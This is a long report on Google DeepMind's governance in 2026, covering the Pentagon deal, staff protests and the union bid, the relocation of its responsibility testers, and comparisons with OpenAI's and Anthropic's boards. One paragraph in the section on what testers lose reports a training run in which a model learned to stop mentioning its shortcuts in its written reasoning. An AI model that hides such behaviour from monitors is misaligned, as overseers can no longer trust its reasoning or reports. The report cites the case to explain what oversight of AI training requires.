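The brief made the customer hesitate but had no real effect on Google's management. The New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported that it added to some officials' worries about relying on Google. They remembered that Google had given up Project Maven and feared it might back out again. Staff pressure may also have made the final terms worse, because a customer worried about protests would want a supplier with no veto, but I know of no evidence for this.

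Turner also drafted 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules. A seven-seat review body, with two seats for the cloud division, would advise Pichai and the chief scientist on contracts. It could delay a contract by at most ten days and couldn't block one, but AI employees would learn from a yearly report if management had overruled it. This was far less than the nine-seat board with three outsiders that DeepMind's founders had wanted. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy employees evaluate the proposal. Turner offered to fly to London to answer their questions but never received an assessment. He couldn't see everything that happened to the proposal, but the contract Google signed contained nothing like it.

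The largest protest came too late to stop the deal. More than 560 employees published an open letter to Pichai on Monday 27 April, and news of the deal broke within hours, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The signatories had believed that negotiations were still going on. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that they argued the only way to keep Google out of harmful uses was to "reject any classified workloads", and that more than 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly. The number of signatories passed 580 and, according to one researcher, reached about a thousand by early May. Google didn't reopen the agreement. Turner learned of the deal from a group chat at 11:45 at night, because Google never announced it internally.

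Few people resigned over the Pentagon agreement at first. Turner left in June without another job. He knew of only one other person who had left because of the agreement, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system. Dean left in August, but there is no public evidence that the agreement was the reason. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She had been building systems to route power through the electrical grid more efficiently.

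Google lost several researchers in 2026 whom it badly wanted to keep, including AlphaFold's John Jumper. But employees told Nolan that people were leaving because rivals offered more money, Google had fallen behind, and shares in a company about to go public could make them rich. Departures for those reasons gave Google reason to pay more and build better models, but not to change its contracts.

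### Why 2018 was different

Staff pressure ended a contract and produced a written ban in 2018, but it failed eight years later, partly because more money was at stake. Google could give up Project Maven without any noticeable effect on its advertising business, while the market for classified AI is now worth tens of billions of dollars, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon had also shown with Anthropic that it would punish a company for refusing.

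Google had also made protest harder. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven, told Fortune that the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after that episode. Layoffs across the industry have made employees less confident that they can safely object. And many people at Google didn't know about the 2026 agreement, so they couldn't have signed a letter about it.

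Staff pressure was therefore a poor substitute for formal oversight, even though it achieved more than most of the formal bodies Google set up. A review board with proper powers would see a contract before anyone signed it. Employees usually learn of one from journalists, after the company has already made a commitment to the customer. They also have to win each new dispute. The employees who protested in 2018 won a rule but no say in changing it, and seven years later two executives announced its removal in a blog post.

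Staff pressure has been more effective at changing how Google treats its employees. Liguori published her employment contract, which barred researchers from ever disparaging DeepMind, even after they left. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Google is now preparing to amend such clauses retroactively. The change could also help outside oversight, since former employees are among the few people who can describe how the laboratory makes decisions.

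### The union bid

On 5 May 2026, employees in London asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, on behalf of about 1,000 staff. Nolan describes it as the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier AI laboratory. She traces the campaign to Google's removal of the weapons pledge in February 2025 and says the Pentagon agreement finally prompted staff to act. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* says supporters want a right to refuse particular projects on moral grounds and an independent ethics oversight body. The oversight body is close to what DeepMind's founders asked for when they sold the company.

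Google rejected voluntary union recognition on 19 May but offered talks through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), this gave the two sides 20 working days to negotiate, which they could extend. If talks fail, unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order an employer to recognise them. The two sides soon disagreed about which employees the union would represent.

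No union had won recognition by 1 December 2026, but staff expected to vote soon. Steinhorn reports that the union would represent 1,200 employees and will win if yes votes outnumber no votes. Organisers hope that more than half the staff will vote. Steinhorn's article relies on two anonymous union supporters and Liguori, so it may make the campaign look stronger than it is. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google has let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices after a new law gave unions a right of access.

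Winning the vote wouldn't settle what the union can negotiate about. A Google spokesperson quoted in AFP's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* described the request the company rejected as one to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday". According to Steinhorn's sources, Google now argues that employees can't bargain over which contracts and technologies they work on. British law gives this argument some support, because when the Central Arbitration Committee orders recognition, the employer has to negotiate only on pay, hours and holidays unless it agrees to include other subjects.

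A right to refuse particular work is the more realistic of the union's two main demands, because it concerns what an employer can require of an employee. It would let a researcher stay out of a weapons project without resigning. It would help much less against an agreement like the one of April 2026, which did not require anyone at Google DeepMind to build a special model for the Pentagon. Anyone who improves Gemini for the public also improves the version on the classified network, so researchers could refuse that work only if they stopped working on Gemini.

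## Where do the safety and responsibility staff sit, and does it matter?

In August 2026, Google told about 90 Google DeepMind employees that they would move to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. These employees test Google's AI models for risks. Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, had defended the Pentagon agreement to employees that spring. Google's AGI safety researchers are a different group and appear to have stayed in the laboratory, though readers could easily have thought otherwise because a DIGITIMES headline called the group being moved an "AI safety team".

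### Three groups that are easy to confuse

The AGI Safety and Alignment Team is Google DeepMind's main group working directly on existential risk (the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future), according to Shah and Farquhar (2026) in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. A Google DeepMind recruitment post describes the team as having two halves. The alignment half looks for ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, and studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. The frontier safety half develops and implements the Frontier Safety Framework. The team already had this structure in October 2024, according to Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*.

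The responsibility team, which Google decided to move, does a wider range of work. According to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), it tests whether models could help someone cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, and it studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. A typical weapons test compares what people with little training can plan with and without a model's help. A study of psychological effects might follow heavy users for several weeks to see whether they become lonelier or more dependent on the chatbot.

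The two teams' work overlaps. An online directory of AI safety groups lists a frontier risk assessment team at Google DeepMind, alongside one that trains models to refuse dangerous requests and one that studies loss of human control, so the laboratory probably kept some of its own capacity to test for severe risks. Outsiders can't tell how much, because Google hasn't explained how these researchers and the responsibility team divided the weapons tests.

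The third group, Trust and Safety, fights abuse of Google's services and serves the whole company. It was already part of global affairs in January 2024, as Dave (2024) reported in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*.

| Group | Main work | Division | Senior executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety and Alignment Team | Research on extreme risks; the Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind | Kavukcuoglu |
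| Responsibility team | Weapons tests; effects of chatbots on users | Global affairs, if the move went ahead | Walker |
| Trust and Safety | Abuse of Google's services; tests of AI products | Global affairs | Walker |

The first row is partly an inference, because Pichai and Hassabis put "Frontier AI research" under Kavukcuoglu in August but didn't mention the safety researchers. Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an anonymous summary, says that teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security would stay. Walker and Kavukcuoglu both report to Pichai, so he is the lowest-ranking person with authority over all three groups.

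### Into the laboratory and out again

Google had already tried putting reviewers in global affairs. In 2018, after the protests over Project Maven, it created a Responsible Innovation team to check projects against its new AI Principles. In 2022 it moved the team into the compliance office of global affairs, saying this would make governance more centralised. Some members feared they would protect Google more than its users.

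Later events don't clearly confirm that fear. Dave reports that the team carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the chatbot Bard, and prompted Google to limit Bard's use of personal pronouns so that users would be less likely to treat it as human. The team had also stopped the release of image generators and voice software that people could have used for deepfakes, though it's unclear whether this was before or after the move. The number of reviews doesn't show how often the team said no. Most projects didn't have to ask for its advice, whereas every project needed a privacy review.

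The team's remit was a more obvious problem. After the merger with Google Brain, Google DeepMind's own Responsibility and Safety Council handled ethical reviews of the most advanced models, including Gemini, so the company's best-known ethics reviewers had no formal role in reviewing its most important model. Their place in global affairs may not have caused this, since the merged laboratory already had a council that could do the job. In January 2024 the team's founder, Jen Gennai, left the post of director, and Google split the staff of about 30, transferring 90% of them to Trust and Safety and leaving the rest where they were. Some of Dave's sources had not heard how reviews would work afterward.

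Three months later, Pichai moved the Responsible AI teams of Google Research into Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility staff had recently joined Trust and Safety, where Google was investing more in testing. This division of labour was sensible because people who studied the models would work beside the developers, who could still change them, while people who dealt with abuse would work on the finished products. Pichai expected the change to clarify who was accountable and strengthen the "feedback loop between models, products, and users".

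The move announced in 2026 would send responsibility staff in the opposite direction. It isn't known how many of the 90 had arrived in 2024, so they may not be the same people. Erin Woo broke the story in The Wall Street Journal after reviewing the internal email announcing the move. The newspaper also saw discussions on an internal message board, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Google planned the move for early September, but there is no public confirmation that it took effect then.

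Cai reported a move of "nontechnical" teams to corporate Google, and the responsibility team may have been among them. That label would be odd for people who test whether a model can help build a biological weapon, which takes knowledge of both biology and machine learning. But an executive might have seen the team as nontechnical because it also studies society and policy.

### The objections and Google's reply

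Members of the team told managers that the move would make their research less independent. They also expected to see less of what the Gemini developers were doing, which could leave them unable to ask the right research questions or spot new threats. Some asked to transfer to research groups staying in Google DeepMind, and Google turned them down.

Google may have had a good reason to refuse the requests. If it had approved them all, the testing team might have lost its biologists or its best engineers and been unable to do its work. But the employees objected seriously enough that they were willing to change jobs to stay in the laboratory. After the refusal, they could either accept the move or leave Google. An experienced tester of AI models could easily have found work at a rival.

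Google denied that the change would harm its safety work. It said it was strengthening the teams' ability "to inform safety for our models and products" by "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together". Google has a fair point about coordination, since Trust and Safety was already in global affairs and the two groups could share methods and avoid running the same test twice. But the staff were worried about their distance from the developers, and moving closer to Trust and Safety does not reduce that distance.

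Everything the public knows about this dispute comes from one newspaper's reporting and Google's short statement. The staff's prediction may also have been wrong. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, published in October, included tests for weapons risks, so this testing had not stopped. But the model had been in development since at least early August, and some of the tests may have taken place before the team was due to move.

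### What testers lose by moving away

Daily News says that the responsibility team would keep its access to Google DeepMind's computing resources. If so, the team can still run large tests, but it also has to know what to test for. If the Gemini developers start training a model to search chemical databases and write to suppliers, a tester who works with them may hear of this in the first week and design a weapons test around it. A tester in another division may not find out until the finished model arrives for review, shortly before the launch. Google can still add filters or delay the release at that point, but training the model differently would be expensive.

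Some dangers are almost impossible to detect without knowing how the developers trained the model. In one training run, an unintended penalty taught a model to stop mentioning some of its shortcuts. A tester who saw only the model's written reasoning could have concluded that its behaviour had improved. To suspect otherwise, the tester would have needed to know about the penalty, which someone could have found only by reading the training settings or talking to the people who ran the experiment.

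Testers also need influence over developers who have other priorities. Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI safety team, argued in an interview recorded in December 2025 that deciding what safety work to do is easier than putting it into practice within the competing constraints of a frontier AI company, according to Wiblin's summary. By July 2026, Shah and Farquhar were writing that their team focused more on "landing things in production". This suggests that even researchers inside the laboratory have to work hard to get their methods into Gemini. People in a lobbying division would have fewer chances to persuade engineers informally and would more often have to send a formal request.

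The argument for moving the testers is that people who share an office, a boss and a deadline with the developers may come to see a late launch as their own failure. In August 2026 the deadline was pressing, because Gemini 3.5 Pro was overdue and Google was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. The responsibility team's budget and its managers' careers now depend on Walker, who has no model to finish. If the team had stayed, they would have depended on Kavukcuoglu, who was already in charge of Gemini.

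Walker also outranks the managers the testers had in the laboratory. If Kavukcuoglu rejected a warning from his own staff, they would have had to go over his head to pursue it. Walker can take the same warning to Pichai as Kavukcuoglu's equal. For a team that wants to delay a launch, this could help more than working near the developers. But Google hasn't announced that Walker can delay a model, and even if he can, he would have to be willing to do it.

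### What independence requires

Banks and other large companies have long faced the same question of whom their risk staff should answer to. Many use a model called the three lines of defence, which the Institute of Internal Auditors set out in a 2013 paper and revised in 2020. The first line is the people who run the business and take its risks. The second is the risk and compliance specialists, who set limits, monitor the first line and challenge its decisions. The third is the internal auditors, who check whether the other two are doing their jobs.

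Jonas Schuett has applied this model to AI companies. He argues that it could expose risks that nobody is responsible for and help a board of directors oversee management. At Google, the Gemini developers are clearly in the first line. The responsibility team belongs in the second, and moving it out of the laboratory separates the two lines more cleanly. The AGI safety team is harder to place because it both builds protections for the models and helps assess whether the models are safe enough. Its members know the protections better than anyone else, but they shouldn't be the only people who judge those protections.

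The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly lets a company meet its requirements by putting an executive in charge of supporting and monitoring risk management, provided that person isn't also responsible for research or product development. Kavukcuoglu is responsible for both. The European Commission's powers over such models began the same month the move was announced. The code is a better argument for the move than the one Google offered, though Google hasn't cited it as a reason and the timing may be a coincidence.

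A second line still works for management, however, and under the model, only the auditors need real independence. According to the institute's 2020 revision, auditors must answer to the board, have full access to people and data, and be free from interference in planning and carrying out their work. The responsibility team does not meet this standard in either place. It answered to the head of the laboratory before the move and would answer to another executive after it. Its members expect less access than they had. Nobody has reported a rule that stops either executive from cancelling one of its studies. It isn't publicly known whether Alphabet's internal auditors look at AI safety tests.

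Separate reporting lines can also give false comfort. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the banks' "three lines of defence" model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibilities had become blurred and that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money. Gemini's developers have a status at Google similar to that of the banks' moneymakers. Ninety testers in another division could write excellent reports that nobody in the laboratory has to act on.

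Global affairs also has its own interests, which affect the team's two kinds of work differently. A lobbying division has little reason to play down a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, since a disaster would bring the harsh regulation it tries to prevent. Its contacts with governments might help the testers learn about threats that officials keep secret. The main danger for the weapons tests is therefore lost access.

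Research on chatbots' psychological effects is more exposed to the global affairs division's interests. If a study found that long conversations with Gemini made some teenagers more isolated, lawmakers could cite it in support of a new law and parents could use it in court. Lobbyists arguing against that law would have a strong reason to want the study reduced, delayed or cancelled. The Gemini developers might dislike the finding too, but they could change the model in response. There is no evidence that global affairs has suppressed such research, but the staff were right to worry about the conflict of interest.

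Testers can work beside developers without answering to the same boss, so Google could have had both access and independence. Some banks seat risk officers near their traders but have them report to a separate chief risk officer. Chief auditors typically have more independence, because they report to the chief executive only on administrative matters and the board approves their appointment, pay and dismissal. Google could have left the responsibility team in the laboratory and given Alphabet's outside directors the same powers over the team's leader. Page and Brin have the votes to replace those directors, but Alphabet would have to disclose the change to investors, whereas it could move the responsibility team with an internal email.

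## Would an independent DeepMind have made safer decisions?

DeepMind never became independent, so nobody knows what it would have decided. The best available evidence is each side's reasoning and the record of other laboratories with unusual owners. Here, a safer decision is one that lowers the chance of severe harm from AI as a whole, not only from one laboratory's models. Refusing to build something dangerous prevents little harm if a less careful competitor builds it a month later.

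### The case for independence

DeepMind's founders never published their full reasoning, but it was probably close to this:

1. Some decisions that make AI safer would cost Alphabet a lot of money.
2. Directors who answer to Alphabet will usually avoid those costs.
3. Directors with no duty to Alphabet's shareholders would accept them more often.
4. An independent board could make its refusals stick.
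5. Therefore an independent DeepMind would have made safer decisions.

The first premise is easy to accept, since Google would have lost revenue or goodwill by refusing the Pentagon agreement or delaying Gemini for more tests. The second premise describes a tendency, and it has exceptions. For example, Google left a drone contest after an ethics review.

The third premise is also plausible, because a public mission would have protected directors who turned down profitable work, and well-known outsiders are hard to silence. But these directors would also have had to keep DeepMind solvent, and a board that has to raise money for next year's salaries may come to think much like Alphabet's.

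The argument is most likely to fail at the fourth premise. A board can stop a release with one vote, but it can keep refusing only if it can still count on having money, computers and staff afterwards. DeepMind would have got most of its computers, and probably most of its money, from Google, the company it was refusing.

### The case for integration

The opposing argument starts from that dependence:

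1. Building the most capable models takes more money and computing power than a laboratory can earn in its early years.
2. A laboratory with a rich owner gets both without having to win over investors.
3. A laboratory that doesn't need investors can afford to be careful.
4. Its leaders also get a say in how the owner uses AI, which affects billions of people.
5. Therefore DeepMind made safer decisions inside Google than it would have made outside.

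The first premise looks stronger now than it did in 2017, when DeepMind's founders hoped for $5 billion in pledges. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. The founders' $5 billion would cover less than 1% of that commitment. Raising money also takes up a leader's time. A second *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine* says Hassabis was spending half his time looking for money in California before the sale.

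The second and third premises held up well until 2022. DeepMind could spend years on protein folding and keep its chatbot unreleased because Google funded the lab. After ChatGPT appeared, Google was in a hurry, and DeepMind came under the kind of pressure investors might otherwise have applied.

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend, because it requires the owner to listen even when following the advice would be expensive. There is no public record of Hassabis talking Google out of a very profitable decision on safety grounds. He may have done so privately, since an executive who wins such an argument has little reason to publicise it. But he had no vote to use if he lost, and he hasn't run the laboratory since August 2026.

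Integration may also have reduced the number of companies racing to build powerful AI. Nick Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman published a simple model of such a race, in which each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Each team's score is its skill minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster. Suppose a team with a skill of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.8, and a rival with a skill of 0.5 chooses 0.4. The first team scores −0.2 and the rival scores 0.1, so the rival wins and the chance of disaster is 60%.

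"Racing to the Precipice", a paper that models AI development as a race between teams, found that adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. If DeepMind had left, Google would still have had Google Brain and a business to protect, so there could have been one more team in the race. The model leaves out a lot, including any board that can refuse to race, but it describes a risk of independence that a better-designed board at DeepMind would not have removed.

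### OpenAI's board in November 2023

"Safety isn't about governance structures," Hassabis told Mallaby after the talks with Google had failed. He was almost certainly right if he meant that no structure is enough without careful leaders, but the evidence from other laboratories is against the stronger claim that structure makes no difference.

OpenAI is the best example for his side. In November 2023 a nonprofit controlled the company, and the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and supplied the computers, but had no seat on the board. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

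Within three days of Altman's dismissal, Microsoft had offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave. Many also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

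OpenAI's board had more legal power over its laboratory than any DeepMind design would have given outsiders, but it still lost to Microsoft, which had chips and offered the staff jobs. This was a poor test of whether such boards make safer decisions, because the directors were not trying to stop a dangerous model when they fired Altman, and they explained themselves so badly that the staff had little reason to support them. They gave a fuller account only later. Fortune (2026) reports that former directors testified in Musk's lawsuit that Altman had misled them.

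DeepMind's founders were also planning for a different conflict, in which they wanted outside board members to side with them against Google. The staff's loyalty to Hassabis would then have strengthened the board. But if the outside members had ever tried to dismiss Hassabis, he could have turned to the staff and Google for support, as Altman did with OpenAI's staff and Microsoft.

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, an American type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. OpenAI's nonprofit kept the right to appoint the directors and received about a quarter of the shares. The attorneys general of Delaware and California attached conditions, including a safety committee that can halt a release. Public officials can enforce these conditions, which makes them stronger than anything Google is known to have promised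 DeepMind. But the conditions didn't stop OpenAI from accepting the Pentagon's "all lawful use" terms a few months later.

### An ice cream company with an independent board

DeepMind's ethics board had a precedent, though Bostrom couldn't think of one in 2017. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. A law paper by Fried and others, which Fortune summarises, uses the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that people guarding a mission in such arrangements may hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. Fried argues that OpenAI's restructuring doesn't solve the underlying problem.

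In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. The following year Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company, over the objections of Ben & Jerry's independent board, and the sales continued. Unilever could bypass the board without abolishing it or changing its powers, because it owned the business and could sell it to someone the board didn't oversee. Google did something similar when it moved the Streams team out of DeepMind and the health reviewers lost their role. To prevent this, an independent board for DeepMind would have needed a veto over transfers of staff and technology as well as over their uses.

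### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic comes closest to what DeepMind's founders wanted. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and it set out its plan for going public in October 2026. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for American share sales, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust of "financially disinterested trustees" that can elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company of the seven co-founders would hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on other matters, including the remaining board seats.

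Outside investors would therefore have almost no say over who runs Anthropic. Amazon and Google mostly hold non-voting stock, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Google thus accepted a deal with Anthropic that it had refused DeepMind, supplying money without getting control. Unlike DeepMind, Anthropic was never owned by Google, so Google had no control to give up.

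The Trust is weaker than its right to elect most of the board suggests. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), it has no authority over strategy or daily management. The directors it elects could dismiss the chief executive, but the Trust can't stop a release itself. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. An older critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that Anthropic hadn't shown the Trust could do anything that stockholders disliked.

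The Trust fills four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board, but one of its directors resigned in May 2026 and the seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a Less Wrong post by loops (2026). That left three directors from the Trust and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally breaks a tie. For about five months, the Trust's directors could not have outvoted the others on a disputed release.

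The trustees aren't mainly AI specialists either. The lawyers who drafted the arrangement wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that it "brings together a group of experts in AI and ethics". But by October 2026 the four trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. These people may be good at questioning management, but they would depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them when a model is dangerous.

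Anthropic's hardest known test came when the Pentagon punished it for keeping its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic lost the contract and still refused to drop the limits. Nobody has reported that the Trust was involved, so the refusal is better evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believed than of how its structure affected the decision. But the structure probably made refusing easier, because investors who feared for their money had few votes to replace those leaders. Pichai, by contrast, had to consider Google's many other government contracts.

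Anthropic kept the limits but still didn't know much about how the military used its model. Reporters asked Amodei about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), he conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system, but said the use didn't break Anthropic's rules because a human had made the final decision.

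Anthropic has also yielded to competitive pressure, which a company can face even if its investors have no vote. The institute found that the company had weakened its pledge to pause development on its own if its models became too dangerous. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

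### Jeff Dean's new company

When Jeff Dean left Google in August 2026, he and several colleagues founded Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. According to Nolan, Dean told The New York Times that being outside a public company leaves room for decisions that aren't purely in the company's financial interest. His reasoning resembles that of DeepMind's founders, and after 27 years at Google he knew its decision-making as well as almost anyone.

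Dean still has ties to Google. Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop, and Google will be its "Cloud partner", according to the memos by Pichai and Hassabis. Alphabet and Discovery Loop haven't disclosed how many shares or votes Alphabet has, whether it can appoint a director, or what happens to the computing contract if they have a dispute. The same kinds of terms would have decided whether DeepMind was independent.

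Public benefit status alone adds little protection. Under Delaware law, normally only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose. In a young company, that means the founders and the main investors, who may well include Alphabet. The status also leaves the directors to decide which risks to take. Discovery Loop may be pursuing one of the most dangerous goals in the field despite its public benefit status, because automating machine learning research could lead to recursive self-improvement.

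| | Who can remove the leaders | Main source of money and computers | What happened under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in November 2023 | The nonprofit's board | Microsoft | The board gave way within five days |
| Anthropic, as proposed in 2026 | The board, with a majority elected by the Trust | Investors and cloud companies, including Amazon and Google | It kept its military limits but weakened its pledge to pause |
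| Google DeepMind | Pichai | Alphabet | Google accepted the Pentagon's terms |
| Discovery Loop | Not disclosed | Alphabet, among others | No known test yet |

### What a better board could and couldn't fix

Jonas Schuett and two colleagues divide the design of an AI ethics board into five questions: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and what resources it has. Their work came too late for DeepMind's founders to use. As far as anyone can tell, DeepMind's ethics board did badly on most of the five. OpenAI's board did much better on legal form and binding decisions, but it still failed.

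OpenAI's failure suggests that anyone designing such a board should also ask what the laboratory needs from people the board doesn't control. A board could prepare by signing computing contracts with two suppliers, keeping enough cash to last a year without new investment, and explaining its concerns to staff before a crisis. Each of these steps is expensive or awkward, and the board would have to take them before it wanted to refuse something.

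Better design does much less about competition between laboratories. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases making a pause depend on what their competitors do. In 2026 a trust elected most of Anthropic's board, a nonprofit appointed OpenAI's, Alphabet owned Google DeepMind, and Mark Zuckerberg controlled Meta. Given these differences in control, the most likely common cause is fear of falling behind. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that voluntary safety rules have begun to erode before governments have replaced them with anything durable.

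An independent DeepMind would have faced the same competitors and had less money. It would probably have made safer decisions than Google about which uses to permit, because refusing a use means losing a contract but doesn't require new funding. It might have been no safer about the pace of training, because a laboratory that falls far behind loses its researchers and backers.

### How outsiders rate the laboratories

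The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes the best-known comparison of AI companies' safety practices. For the July 2026 edition, it collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert graded only areas within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

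| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |

Google DeepMind came third overall, and its widest gap with Anthropic was in governance. The reviewers recommended an executive risk officer and an independent audit. They also found it unclear which internal body could halt a release without executives' agreement. OpenAI has a related problem because its leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group.

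One of the governance indicators is the company's structure and mandate, so the experts gave credit for independence directly. This limits how much we can infer about ownership from the order, which has the subsidiary at the bottom, but it explains only part of the gap. Converting the letter grades in the table back into points gives Anthropic an average lead of 0.60 over Google DeepMind, which falls to 0.46 when governance is left out.

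A bigger problem for the comparison is that a company's structure reflects the people who chose it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of concerns about safety, then set up a trust and hired people who shared those concerns. They might have published just as much and tested just as carefully in an ordinary company. Independence doesn't guarantee a good score either, since Mistral, an independent French start-up, came last with 0.33.

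The scores also depend on what companies choose to disclose, and the institute admits it can't verify their claims. Some indicators reward cooperation or agreement with the institute, such as answering its survey or endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. One of the institute's founders, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic, but the outside experts did the grading, so his investments probably didn't affect the scores.

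Comparing one laboratory before and after a change of control would be more informative than comparing three different companies. The evidence for the July edition ended two months before Kavukcuoglu took over Google DeepMind, so the next edition could allow a first comparison. But a change in the grade would be hard to interpret, because Google also planned to move its responsibility team and released Gemini 4 within about ten weeks of his appointment.
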